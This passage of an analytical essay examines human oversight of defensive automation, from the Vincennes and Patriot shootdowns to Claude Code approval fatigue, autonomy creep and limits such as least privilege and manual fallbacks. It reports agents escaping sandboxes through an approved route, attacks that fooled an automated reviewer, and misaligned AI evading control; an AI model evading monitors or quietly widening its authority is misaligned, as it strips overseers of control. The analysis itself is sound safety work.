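The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares data tapes from the USS *Vincennes* with what the crew remembered. The tapes show an aircraft that climbed steadily, stayed inside a civilian air corridor and sent a civilian identification (IFF) code, but the crew told their captain, Will Rogers, that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship.

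The F-14 report came from a mistake with the IFF equipment. An operator aimed his query at the airliner as it took off, but the query area did not follow the aircraft, and he left it over the airport for almost 90 seconds. The equipment probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew also checked the timetable but failed to find the flight. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the missed listing partly to the darkness in the control room, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure.

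The false altitude is harder to explain, because the petty officer who kept calling out that the aircraft was descending had a screen that showed it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed on the reports without checking his own screen, where he could have seen the climb. Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large display that could not show altitude in real time. Another officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

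Seven minutes passed between detection and the decision to fire, but Rogers knew of a possible threat for only about four of them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Fogarty concluded that stress may have led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected, which medical experts called "scenario fulfillment". He recommended no punishment and assigned part of the responsibility to Iran for letting an airliner fly towards a battle.

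Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings. Crowe had reason to be careful because he had told the public that the plane was diving and outside its corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The tapes proved him and the crew wrong. They were the most reliable evidence because they were recorded automatically and the crew could not alter them, but they came too late to save the passengers.

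Aegis might not have spared the airliner if it had been in charge. Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type. The crew had labelled the flight "unknown, assumed enemy" as soon as it crossed the coast, and a rule to fire at any aircraft with that label that kept approaching and ignored warnings would also have destroyed it. Better displays were a more promising remedy than putting Aegis in charge, and the investigators recommended showing altitude on the large screens.

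### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews made almost the opposite mistake by trusting a computer that was wrong. On 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at them. They queried it by IFF, got no reply and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

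The crew could check very little in that minute. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted IFF codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture. Waiting might have saved the Tornado, since the computer would probably have reclassified it once its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to fire early and trust the system.

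The British board of inquiry listed all of this as contributing to the accident, along with classification criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the kinds Iraq might have. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US investigation, which was narrower, traced the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and found that the crew had followed procedure. Both accounts can be true, but the British one is more useful for prevention, because transponders sometimes fail and a defence that shoots down a friendly aircraft when one does has too little protection against an ordinary fault.

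Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare for a possible launch, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

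A news report in the AI Incident Database summarises the US military's findings differently. In that version, the battery and headquarters both mistook the jet itself for a missile. In both versions, involving headquarters did not help because the people there also believed there was a missile.

A utility could repeat the launcher mistake if it disconnected a defensive agent from the breakers but did not cancel the agent's pending commands. If an engineer later reconnected the agent just to have it available, those commands might open the breakers immediately. Restoring an agent's access should therefore never trigger an action by itself.

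An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight and blames the Army for trusting the system naively and training its crews too little. He had warned about these problems in a 1992 paper. Ding (2024) examines an earlier stage, when the military develops its software. He argues in *Machine failing* that if operators first try a system when it is almost finished, developers can no longer change the basic design, and the interface is often confusing. Patriot's "ready" setting fits his argument, since its effect depended on a mode that the officer either did not know about or forgot.

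### How good is the overall record?

These mistakes happened alongside successes. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending in 2003. The board counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The missiles were slower and simpler targets than the Scuds of 1991, but automatic operation clearly helped protect people.

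Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft while defending against nine enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so it shot down about one in every 20,500. Even that low rate produced two friendly losses against only nine missiles, because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. Detectors of cyberattacks on power grids have the same problem, since attacks are rare compared with normal activity.

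The board called Patriot's procedures "largely automatic" and judged them better suited to a heavy missile attack than to skies full of friendly aircraft. It wanted operators to have more control, but human control can also weaken the defence. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

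Automated air defences can also fail by not firing. Ding discusses a Patriot battery that failed in 1991, because of a software error, to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Close supervision of each shot would not have helped, because the system never showed the crew a target. Automated defences can also face more targets than they can handle. Israel says Iron Dome destroys around 90 percent of the rockets it tries to intercept, but thousands of cheap rockets overwhelmed it in October 2023, according to The Conway Daily Sun.

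Supporters of supervised automation can reasonably cite the record of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot. These systems have been in service for about four decades, and none is known to have kept firing while its crew tried to stop it. CSIS's *Patriot* counts 18 countries that use the Patriot system. However, an anti-aircraft gun in South Africa fired out of control during a 2007 exercise and killed nine soldiers. Officials blamed a mechanical fault.

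This record is good evidence that people can contain malfunctions in machines with fixed rules. It is much weaker evidence about misalignment, because a system that only applies a list of criteria cannot try to evade its crew's control. Crews also kept the automatic modes switched off for long periods of those forty years. Having a person at the controls does not guarantee supervision. The Army general who asked for help after the 2003 shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley considers a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

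### Friendly fire since 2024

Modern equipment has not removed these problems. On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea and fired at a second one, which escaped. Both people in the first jet ejected safely. The ship had had a major air defence upgrade and was the most advanced of its class, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*.

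The Gettysburg's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was malfunctioning, and the operators who had just come on shift did not know, The Washington Times (2025) reports. The returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, although other data suggested they were friendly. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the mistake to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge the mistake strongly enough. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and its watch team did not understand that night's flight plan, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

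Someone then radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigation's finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. This matters for any system with an off switch, because the people in charge had the authority to stop and had heard a reason to, but still had to work out what was happening.

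The 2026 fighting with Iran has produced more friendly fire but little evidence about automation. Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E jets in March, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, and New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treated them as a warning about AI. But Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* describes later reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired all three missiles. If those reports are right, the incident shows how badly a pilot can misidentify friendly aircraft and has little to do with AI.

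On 4 December, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. The US military's preliminary explanation is "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The article does not cover what part software played.

### AI-guided weapons in Ukraine and plans for Golden Dome

Ukraine uses machine learning in air defence. Its forces fly small interceptor drones at Russian attack drones, and a pilot usually steers the interceptor close to its target. On some interceptors, image-recognition software takes over for the final approach, when jamming may cut the radio link and small corrections have to be made very quickly. Ukrainian developers have also built Sky Sentinel, a machine-gun turret that uses AI to find drones, track them and aim. Public accounts of these weapons come mostly from their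 makers and the military, who have more reason to publicise hits than mistakes.

In this arrangement, the pilot chooses the target before the software takes over, which is sensible because the pilot has more time for that choice than for the final corrections. This division of work suits a turret that searches the sky by itself less well. A turret also has to stand near whatever it protects, such as a power station, so stray bullets could hit the people or equipment there.

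Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would operate on a much larger scale. President Trump ordered work on it in January 2025, and that May he said it would cost about $175 billion and be working in under three years. It would connect existing defences such as Patriot and Aegis with new satellites and with interceptors in orbit. The orbital interceptors are still in development, so nobody can yet judge how well people would supervise them.

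The orbital interceptors are meant to hit a long-range missile while its engines are still burning, which lasts roughly three to five minutes, so a person would have little time to decide whether to fire. Suppose a missile burns for 180 seconds, satellites need 50 seconds to detect it and work out its course, and the nearest interceptor needs 110 seconds to reach it. Someone would have 20 seconds to decide whether it was an attack or a space launch. Hawley cites an American law that barred agencies from developing such defences unless firing required an "affirmative human decision". In his experience, though, officials have considered similar requirements met with little more than a "warm body" at the controls.

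### Limits of fuel, ammunition and range

A weapon that escapes control eventually runs out of ammunition or power. Phalanx fires about 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of roughly 1,550, so it would be empty after about 20 seconds of continuous fire. An interceptor drone has a small battery, and a Patriot launcher needs people to reload it. This is why Dubber and Lazar worry more about rogue software, which could copy itself, than about rogue drones.

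The harm can be large despite these limits. The Vincennes shot down an airliner with only two missiles. A Patriot launcher carries at least four and can hit aircraft many kilometres away, so one malfunctioning launcher near a busy airport could kill hundreds of people before anyone disabled it. A defensive weapon that fired all its ammunition at false targets would also leave the power station it was protecting with no defence against the next real attack. A mistaken shot at a foreign aircraft could start fighting that continued long after the launcher was empty.

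Networks weaken the limits further, because one error can reach many weapons. Coalition forces had about 60 Patriot units in the 2003 war. If each had 16 interceptors ready, an error in one unit could waste 16 on false targets, but a shared command system that sent the same false tracks to every unit could waste all 960. A misaligned AI controlling such a network would also have launchers in many places, so disabling one would not stop it.

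Networks can also prevent mistakes. The battery that shot down the Tornado might have recognised it as friendly if it had had better links to other units, and the Defense Science Board wanted air defences to share far more information. The danger comes mainly from sharing the authority to fire. Every battery could receive the same tracks while each crew still approved its own shots, at least against aircraft, where there is more time.

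Those crews would also need their own evidence. In 1988, the crew of the Vincennes asked the admiral in command of their task force for permission to fire, and he agreed on condition that they warn the aircraft first. But he had no usable live data link, so he could not check the crew's claim that the aircraft was an F-14, and his approval added no new information to the decision.

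## Does human authority over defensive AI shrink over time?

Critics of defensive AI expect more human approvals to become formalities, like the admiral's approval of the shot at Flight 655, and others to disappear. This is autonomy creep, in which a system gradually gains authority to act without approval, without any single decision to grant it.

The claim is that people give an AI a permission for an emergency or a narrow task, the permission widens, and they seldom withdraw it. For example, a utility might let an agent block remote connections during an attack. Nobody removes the permission afterward, because it is doing no visible harm. A year later, a software update lets the agent block connections to more kinds of equipment, and the engineers have stopped reading its reports. The agent now controls remote access to the whole network, though no manager decided that it should.

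An AI's authority can also grow while its written permissions stay the same, if people approve whatever it proposes. Managers who instead review its record and deliberately give it more power may be making a mistake, but they have made a decision and can reverse it.

### Fast attacks and too many alerts

Some attacks leave no time for a person to approve the response. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) give the example of a grid operator that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, while the procedures for authorising this take minutes or longer. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* calls this mismatch the "governance latency gap". The operator then has to authorise the action in advance, when setting the system's rules, rather than during the attack. The US Army also gives the lack of time for approval as a reason for wanting Project Griffin's agents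 to act by themselves.

Speed is a weaker argument for automation if the automated response misses more attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a security team at a large technology company. Human review contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment took 8.9 minutes but contained only 17 attacks, and about two of its 16 actions a day were wrongful.

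The number of alerts also puts pressure on human authority. The simplest detection rules in Canale's simulation found 73 percent of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. If each took five minutes to check, the company would need 48 people doing nothing else. Better methods raised far fewer false alarms, but the share of attacks found fell by half when the network grew tenfold and the analysts' capacity stayed the same. Tired analysts also make worse decisions, according to earlier research cited in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026).

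A growing company therefore has good reason to let AI sort the alerts. In the simulation, a language model removed 90 percent of the false alarms it saw, but it also discarded every alert for 31 to 44 percent of the attacks. A team using the model could personally approve every response, but the AI would still decide which attacks the team heard about.

### Trust after a run of correct actions

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies, can get worse when the system has a good record. In a 2016 review, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen an agent make 500 correct decisions has had little practice at spotting a wrong one.

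*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on how people's reliance on AI varies with their knowledge of it. Participants, 9,000 adults in nine countries, had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile. They were then given advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random.

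In one experiment, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after about 20 percent of the AI's recommendations. The rate was 25 percent among people with moderate experience and 16 percent among those with the most. This is evidence against the simple view that more experience always brings more trust. But the experiment tested different people once each, so it can't show how one operator's trust changes over the years. Some of the AI's advice was also right, so the rates measure how often people relied on it, not how often doing so led them to a wrong answer.

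In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Across all the trials analysed, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent and the public in 9 percent. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the team estimated that about 8 percent of cadets and 18 percent of the public would follow it.

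Training may explain the difference, but the experiment did not test that. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of the trials, so distrust was much more common than excessive trust. But a 12-minute survey with no consequences is a poor guide to how operators behave in a control room, where they work with the same system every day.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data from a situation closer to that one. It covers the use of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users who had completed 750 sessions. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for new users.

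Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical of the same figures, noting that these users don't intervene much more often. The reasons for interrupting support the more sceptical reading. The most common was to supply missing technical information or corrections, and the next was that Claude was slow or doing too much. These users were often trying to get the work finished, so their interruptions don't show that they would notice a dangerous action.

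Individual users may also have changed less than the figures suggest. People who reached 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the start, and more cautious users may have quit earlier.

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a wargame in which analysts deliberately gave an AI assistant called CyberAlly more authority as they came to trust it. They checked its decisions at first, then let it take more actions on its own. The share of incident tickets it created automatically rose from 10 to 75 percent, and response times fell by more than 60 percent. Analysts could reverse its mistaken blocks, and it still needed approval to restart a service. Growing trust could also expand an AI's authority without anyone planning it.

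### Approval as a formality

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked most users to approve each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users approved 97 percent of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude asked them to approve, so they could be critical when a request seemed to deserve attention.

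Anthropic then tested that attention directly. A research company hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

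The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer at a substation would. That could explain why the rate was low overall, but not why it declined, because the stakes were just as low at the start of the session.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct the AI's errors if doing so required extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. An analyst who can accept an agent's proposal with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it is similarly tempted to let errors through.

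Claude Code users also granted permissions that outlasted the task. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let Claude run some commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A user who wrote such a rule to avoid approving one harmless script gave Claude far more authority than the script needed.

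### Competition and staff cuts

A company can get more work out of its AI by removing human approvals. Anthropic found that business customers using its automatic mode completed about 25 percent more code changes, though keen users might have been more productive anyway. Such results give competitors a reason to do the same. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, organisations that deploy AI may face pressure to spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop, such as limiting an AI's permissions and access or keeping it out of critical settings.

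Most of the available evidence of this is about companies that develop AI. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports that safety researchers are increasingly concerned that developers are tolerating more risk before they act, releasing models without published safety tests and switching off safeguards between generations. Anthropic released Mythos 5 without some of its safety training, partly because employees found that version more usable, which shows that a developer can put convenience ahead of safety even when no competitor is involved.

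Many utilities are local monopolies, so they will not lose customers to a neighbour that automates first. Pressure to automate is more likely to reach them through their suppliers. Security products are easier to sell if they interrupt staff less often, and a utility may accept a product's default settings without examining them.

Staff cuts could then make the change hard to reverse. Suppose a utility cuts its security team from ten people to three because an AI handles most of the alerts. If the AI starts making mistakes, the three could switch it off, but each would then have more than three times as much work as before the utility adopted the AI. They would probably leave it on and tolerate the mistakes.

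The remaining staff may also lose skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors who had worked with AI for several months became about 6 percent worse at finding tumours without it. The study cannot show whether grid operators, who rarely face emergencies but train on simulators, would lose more skill than the doctors or less.

### Wars between smaller powers

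War could speed up the loss of human authority over defensive AI. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that researchers have focused on a possible war between great powers and neglected other conflicts, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

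They argue that a government at war is short of time and people, and may decide that losing is a greater danger than using an AI it has not fully tested. It then gives the AI riskier permissions, such as access to military data or the ability to issue commands, because speed seems worth the risk. In a long war, they add, officials who would have supervised the AI leave, die or move to other work, and the AI takes over some of their duties. By the time anyone notices a problem, the government may depend on the system too much to remove it.

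Kempkey and colleagues think the case is strongest for fragile states in long conflicts. The case also requires those states to have AI capable enough to be dangerous, which they might get from an ally or by downloading an open-weight model.

They call this the most speculative part of their paper and do not estimate a probability. Two links in particular need testing: whether these wars make leaders feel more threatened, and whether leaders who feel threatened give AI more access and authority. As a counterargument, they suggest that a government may become more cautious during a war, because an unpredictable system could cause a military disaster, and may prefer a slower system it knows to be reliable. Good oversight might survive, and AI could strengthen a weak government by improving its records and reducing corruption.

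The counterargument is plausible for weapons, because commanders quickly see when they fail. It is less convincing for an agent that protects a power company's network, because its mistakes may be hard to distinguish from war damage. Ukraine's interceptor drones don't clearly support either view. The war has pushed Ukraine to automate the drones' final approach, but a pilot usually still chooses the target. Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing what a country allows AI systems to do before, during and after a war. The period after the war matters most, because a permission that ends with the war is not an example of creep.

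### When human approval is the weaker safeguard

Anthropic's experiment suggests that replacing human approval with an AI check can improve safety. In automatic mode, a separate AI checks each of the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems. This checker blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that it had allowed. Adding human review of every command would have raised the share caught only slightly, to 89.6 percent.

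Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in automatic mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. In addition, an AI model graded the harm, and Anthropic sells the product it was studying.

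These results support replacing an inattentive person with an automated reviewer, but not letting an agent act without any reviewer. Even after Anthropic improved the automated reviewer, it missed 7 percent of the artificial attacks that Apollo Research devised to defeat it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

How dangerous it is for a utility to wait for human approval depends on the attack and the response. Booz Allen's AI agents took just over 16 minutes to reach an industrial control network in its laboratory. At the response times in Canale's simulation, an automatic defence would have acted before then, while one that waited for a human would have been too late. This is only a rough comparison because the two tests used different networks. It also supports blocking connections without approval more strongly than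 opening breakers without approval, because opening a breaker by mistake would itself cause an outage.

### Cases in which people kept or took back authority

Defensive AI has not always gained authority over time. Yazdinejad and colleagues report that most infrastructure operators still keep their defensive systems within tight limits. These systems are typically allowed to isolate part of a computer network, but a person has to authorise physical switching or changes to the relays that protect equipment. The researchers describe agents that choose their own responses without real-time approval as largely conceptual or at an early stage.

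A 2026 industry survey sponsored by Nozomi Networks and others also suggests that adoption is cautious. Although 87.7 percent of respondents were using, testing or planning to use AI for OT security, only 7.9 percent had deployed it for several functions. Nozomi sells OT security products, so it has little reason to understate adoption. However, slow adoption may only mean that human authority has had little time to shrink.

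Organisations have also withdrawn authority after errors. The US Army's Patriot crews were allowed to use automatic mode during the 1991 emergency, which fits the claim that human authority shrinks over time, but the Air Force took away their freedom to fire after the friendly-fire deaths of 2003. That reversal followed a highly visible, fatal accident. A defensive agent that blocked a few legitimate connections each week might never cause an incident serious enough to prompt a similar reversal.

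Software can restore human authority before an accident happens. Claude Code's automatic mode removes most approval requests, but if its automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval. The mode also suspends the broadest standing permissions that users have written, at least until they switch to another mode.

These cases show that authority doesn't move only from humans to AI, but an agent can still end up with most permissions if its operator grants them at a higher rate than it withdraws them. For example, an agent might start with none of 100 possible permissions. If each month the operator granted 5 percent of the permissions the agent lacked and withdrew 1 percent of those it had, the agent would hold about 44 after one year and 74 after three, and the number would level off at about 83. If the operator withdrew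 5 percent a month instead, the number would level off at 50.

The evidence supports a common tendency among software developers to give up authority over AI as time passes. Their standing rules are spreading, they use full automatic approval more as they gain experience, and their attention falls within a single session. They also have less to fear from a mistake than a grid operator does, since Anthropic judged only 0.8 percent of its agents' actions to be irreversible. For infrastructure, the tendency is plausible but unmeasured. None of these studies followed a utility's permissions over several years, which would be necessary to learn how often an operator withdraws one.

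## Which limits keep the benefit while containing the failure?

An operator can deploy defensive AI but limit it by deciding in advance what it may reach, which actions it may take alone and how people will manage without it. Sharma and Pursiainen call this "bounded autonomy". A limit is worthwhile if it prevents more harm from control failures than it adds from attacks, and some limits do this much better than others.

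### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a system only the access and permissions its task requires. This limits both the damage from a malfunction and what an intruder gains by taking over the agent. Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, gives a hypothetical example in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. A company lets an AI agent write to any file on its computers so that it can install patches. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, which destroys evidence. An agent that could write only to the folders it had to patch could not have deleted the logs.

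Least privilege does not slow the agent's response to an attack the operator foresaw, but in an unexpected attack the agent may lack a permission it needs and have to ask for it. The five countries' agencies recommend temporary credentials for privileged actions. These reduce the delay if software issues them, but an attacker might deceive that software too.

This limit can still fail. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, their one approved route for installing software. A utility that leaves an agent one connection therefore has to harden that connection too.

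Expiry dates can slow autonomy creep. An agent that gained 5 percent of its missing permissions each month and lost 1 percent of those it held would end up with about 83 out of 100. If the operator granted permissions at the same rate, but each one instead expired after a year and half were renewed, the agent would end up with about 55. It would keep a permission past its expiry date only if the operator decided to renew it.

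### Advice without the power to act

An AI that can only give advice cannot open a breaker by mistake. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partners, recommends sending data out of the operational technology network to the AI without giving the AI a persistent connection back in. If the link carries data only outward, even a misaligned AI has to persuade a person to act for it.

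That may not be hard, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as separate temperature and vibration sensors or their own senses. An engineer who hears a pump running normally has reason to question an AI's report that the pump has failed.

Requiring approval slows the defense more than any of the other limits. If an attack took 16 minutes, like Booz Allen's, a ten-minute approval would leave a utility about six minutes to detect the intruder and respond. The delay matters much less when the work can wait. The California ISO's reviewers, for example, check the AI's advice on the next day's outages and still finish in time.

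### Reversible actions only

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) advises organisations to limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". An AI agent can take these actions at full speed, but it needs a person's approval for drastic actions, such as wiping an infected computer.

A time limit reverses each action automatically. In Canale's simulation, an automatic defence took about 16 actions a day, two of them wrongful. If each wrongful action blocked a connection until someone noticed eight hours later, the company would lose 16 hours of service a day across its connections. If blocks lapsed after 15 minutes unless a person renewed them, it would lose half an hour. But staff would have to review each of the 16 blocks within 15 minutes, or real intruders could wait for their blocks to lapse.

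This limit works only if the consequences can be reversed as well as the command. An operator can close a breaker again in a second, but that doesn't undo the harm to a patient whose ventilator stopped. The Iberian blackout is the best evidence of this, because each power plant that disconnected could later reconnect, but by then the disconnections had together blacked out two countries. Temporarily blocking a remote connection is usually reversible in both senses, while disconnecting a power station often isn't.

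The Australian advice is ambiguous here because it also calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions". Blocking a connection changes the state of a network, so a strict reading would require approval for every block. A more sensible reading is that the agent can make brief, local blocks without approval but needs it for anything that moves physical equipment.

### Staged updates and different models

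Staged updates limit the damage from a flaw that arrives with a new version, as the flaw behind the CrowdStrike outage did. Suppose a supplier updates 1 percent of its customers on Monday, another 9 percent on Tuesday and the rest on Wednesday. A version that crashes immediately would affect only 1 percent of them. But 90 percent of customers would wait two days for protection against a new attack, which could be too long if criminals are already using it.

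Staging is much less effective against rare errors. A new version might misjudge a command that each utility needs about once a year. In a two-week trial at five utilities, the chance that any of them will need that command is less than one in five. The supplier would have to test such commands deliberately, on recorded data or in a simulator. Customers also need to be able to restore the previous version, because they may discover the error only after everyone has updated.

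Using different models for different operators limits the damage from a flaw that would otherwise make every utility fail at once. It doesn't slow any agent down, but some utilities would have to use a weaker model or one from a supplier that can afford less testing. The evidence for this limit is also weaker than for the others, because the test incidents of 2026 suggest that models from different developers may share some important faults.

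Utilities are unlikely to diversify their models on their own. Each would choose the best model it could afford, because sharing a model with its neighbours doesn't change its own chance of failure. A regulator or regional grid operator would have to set a limit, such as no more than a fifth of generating capacity under any one model. The five countries' guidance on agents recommends having redundant agents check one another's work but doesn't address whether neighbouring operators should use different models.

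### Manual control and other fallbacks

A fallback that doesn't depend on the computers the AI controls limits how long any failure lasts, including one caused by misalignment. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them.

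CISA recommends a fallback to either manual control or traditional automation. Manual control can be too slow, as it was in the Iberian blackout. For tasks that must be done in milliseconds, such as disconnecting a faulty line, the fallback has to be automated. A utility that replaced its protective relays with AI would have no fallback fast enough for these tasks, even if it kept every manual switch.

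Keeping a fallback doesn't slow the AI while the AI is working. But staff, training and spare equipment cost money, so managers may be tempted to cut the fallback after several quiet years. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to test how their defence would continue if the AI failed, was compromised or became unreliable. It also suggests asking suppliers how a customer can disable the AI. A utility should settle this before it signs the contract.

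### Putting the worst outcomes beyond software's reach

All of these limits except manual control rely at least partly on software to restrain other software. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed a method called Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering that avoids this reliance for the most serious failures. Steffenson's *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* describes three tasks: find the functions that must not fail, work out exactly how the system delivers them, and change the engineering so that no digital command can cause the worst outcomes.

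Suppose a water plant treats 10 million litres a day and adds 10 milligrams of caustic soda per litre, or 100 kilograms a day, to make the water less corrosive. Suppose also that the water becomes dangerous at 50 milligrams per litre.

1. The engineers identify the worst outcome, which is poisoning the town.
2. They trace how it could happen. The pump can deliver 1,000 kilograms a day, so a command to run at full speed would raise the concentration to 100 milligrams per litre.
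3. They install a smaller pump that can deliver at most 200 kilograms a day. At full speed, the concentration is now 20 milligrams per litre.
4. They look for another way to cause the same harm. If software also reduced the flow of water to a quarter, the concentration would reach 80 milligrams per litre. They add a mechanical switch that cuts power to the pump whenever the flow falls below half its normal rate. The highest possible concentration is then 40 milligrams per litre.

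The same dose limit would constrain a hacker, a malfunctioning AI and a misaligned AI, unless they persuaded someone to change the equipment. The redesign reduces the harm from a control failure even if nobody knows how likely one is, and it doesn't delay the plant's cyber defences. But the plant cannot quickly raise the dose above the limit if the water supply changes, and the switch may stop the pump on a night when people use little water.

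The method works best when a system can provide its service without being able to cause the dangerous outcome. A water system doesn't need a pump that can poison a town, but a substation has to be able to disconnect customers. Engineers therefore can't remove every digital route to a blackout without giving up remote control. But they can add devices that prevent software from destroying a transformer, so that a blackout lasts hours instead of the months a replacement might take.

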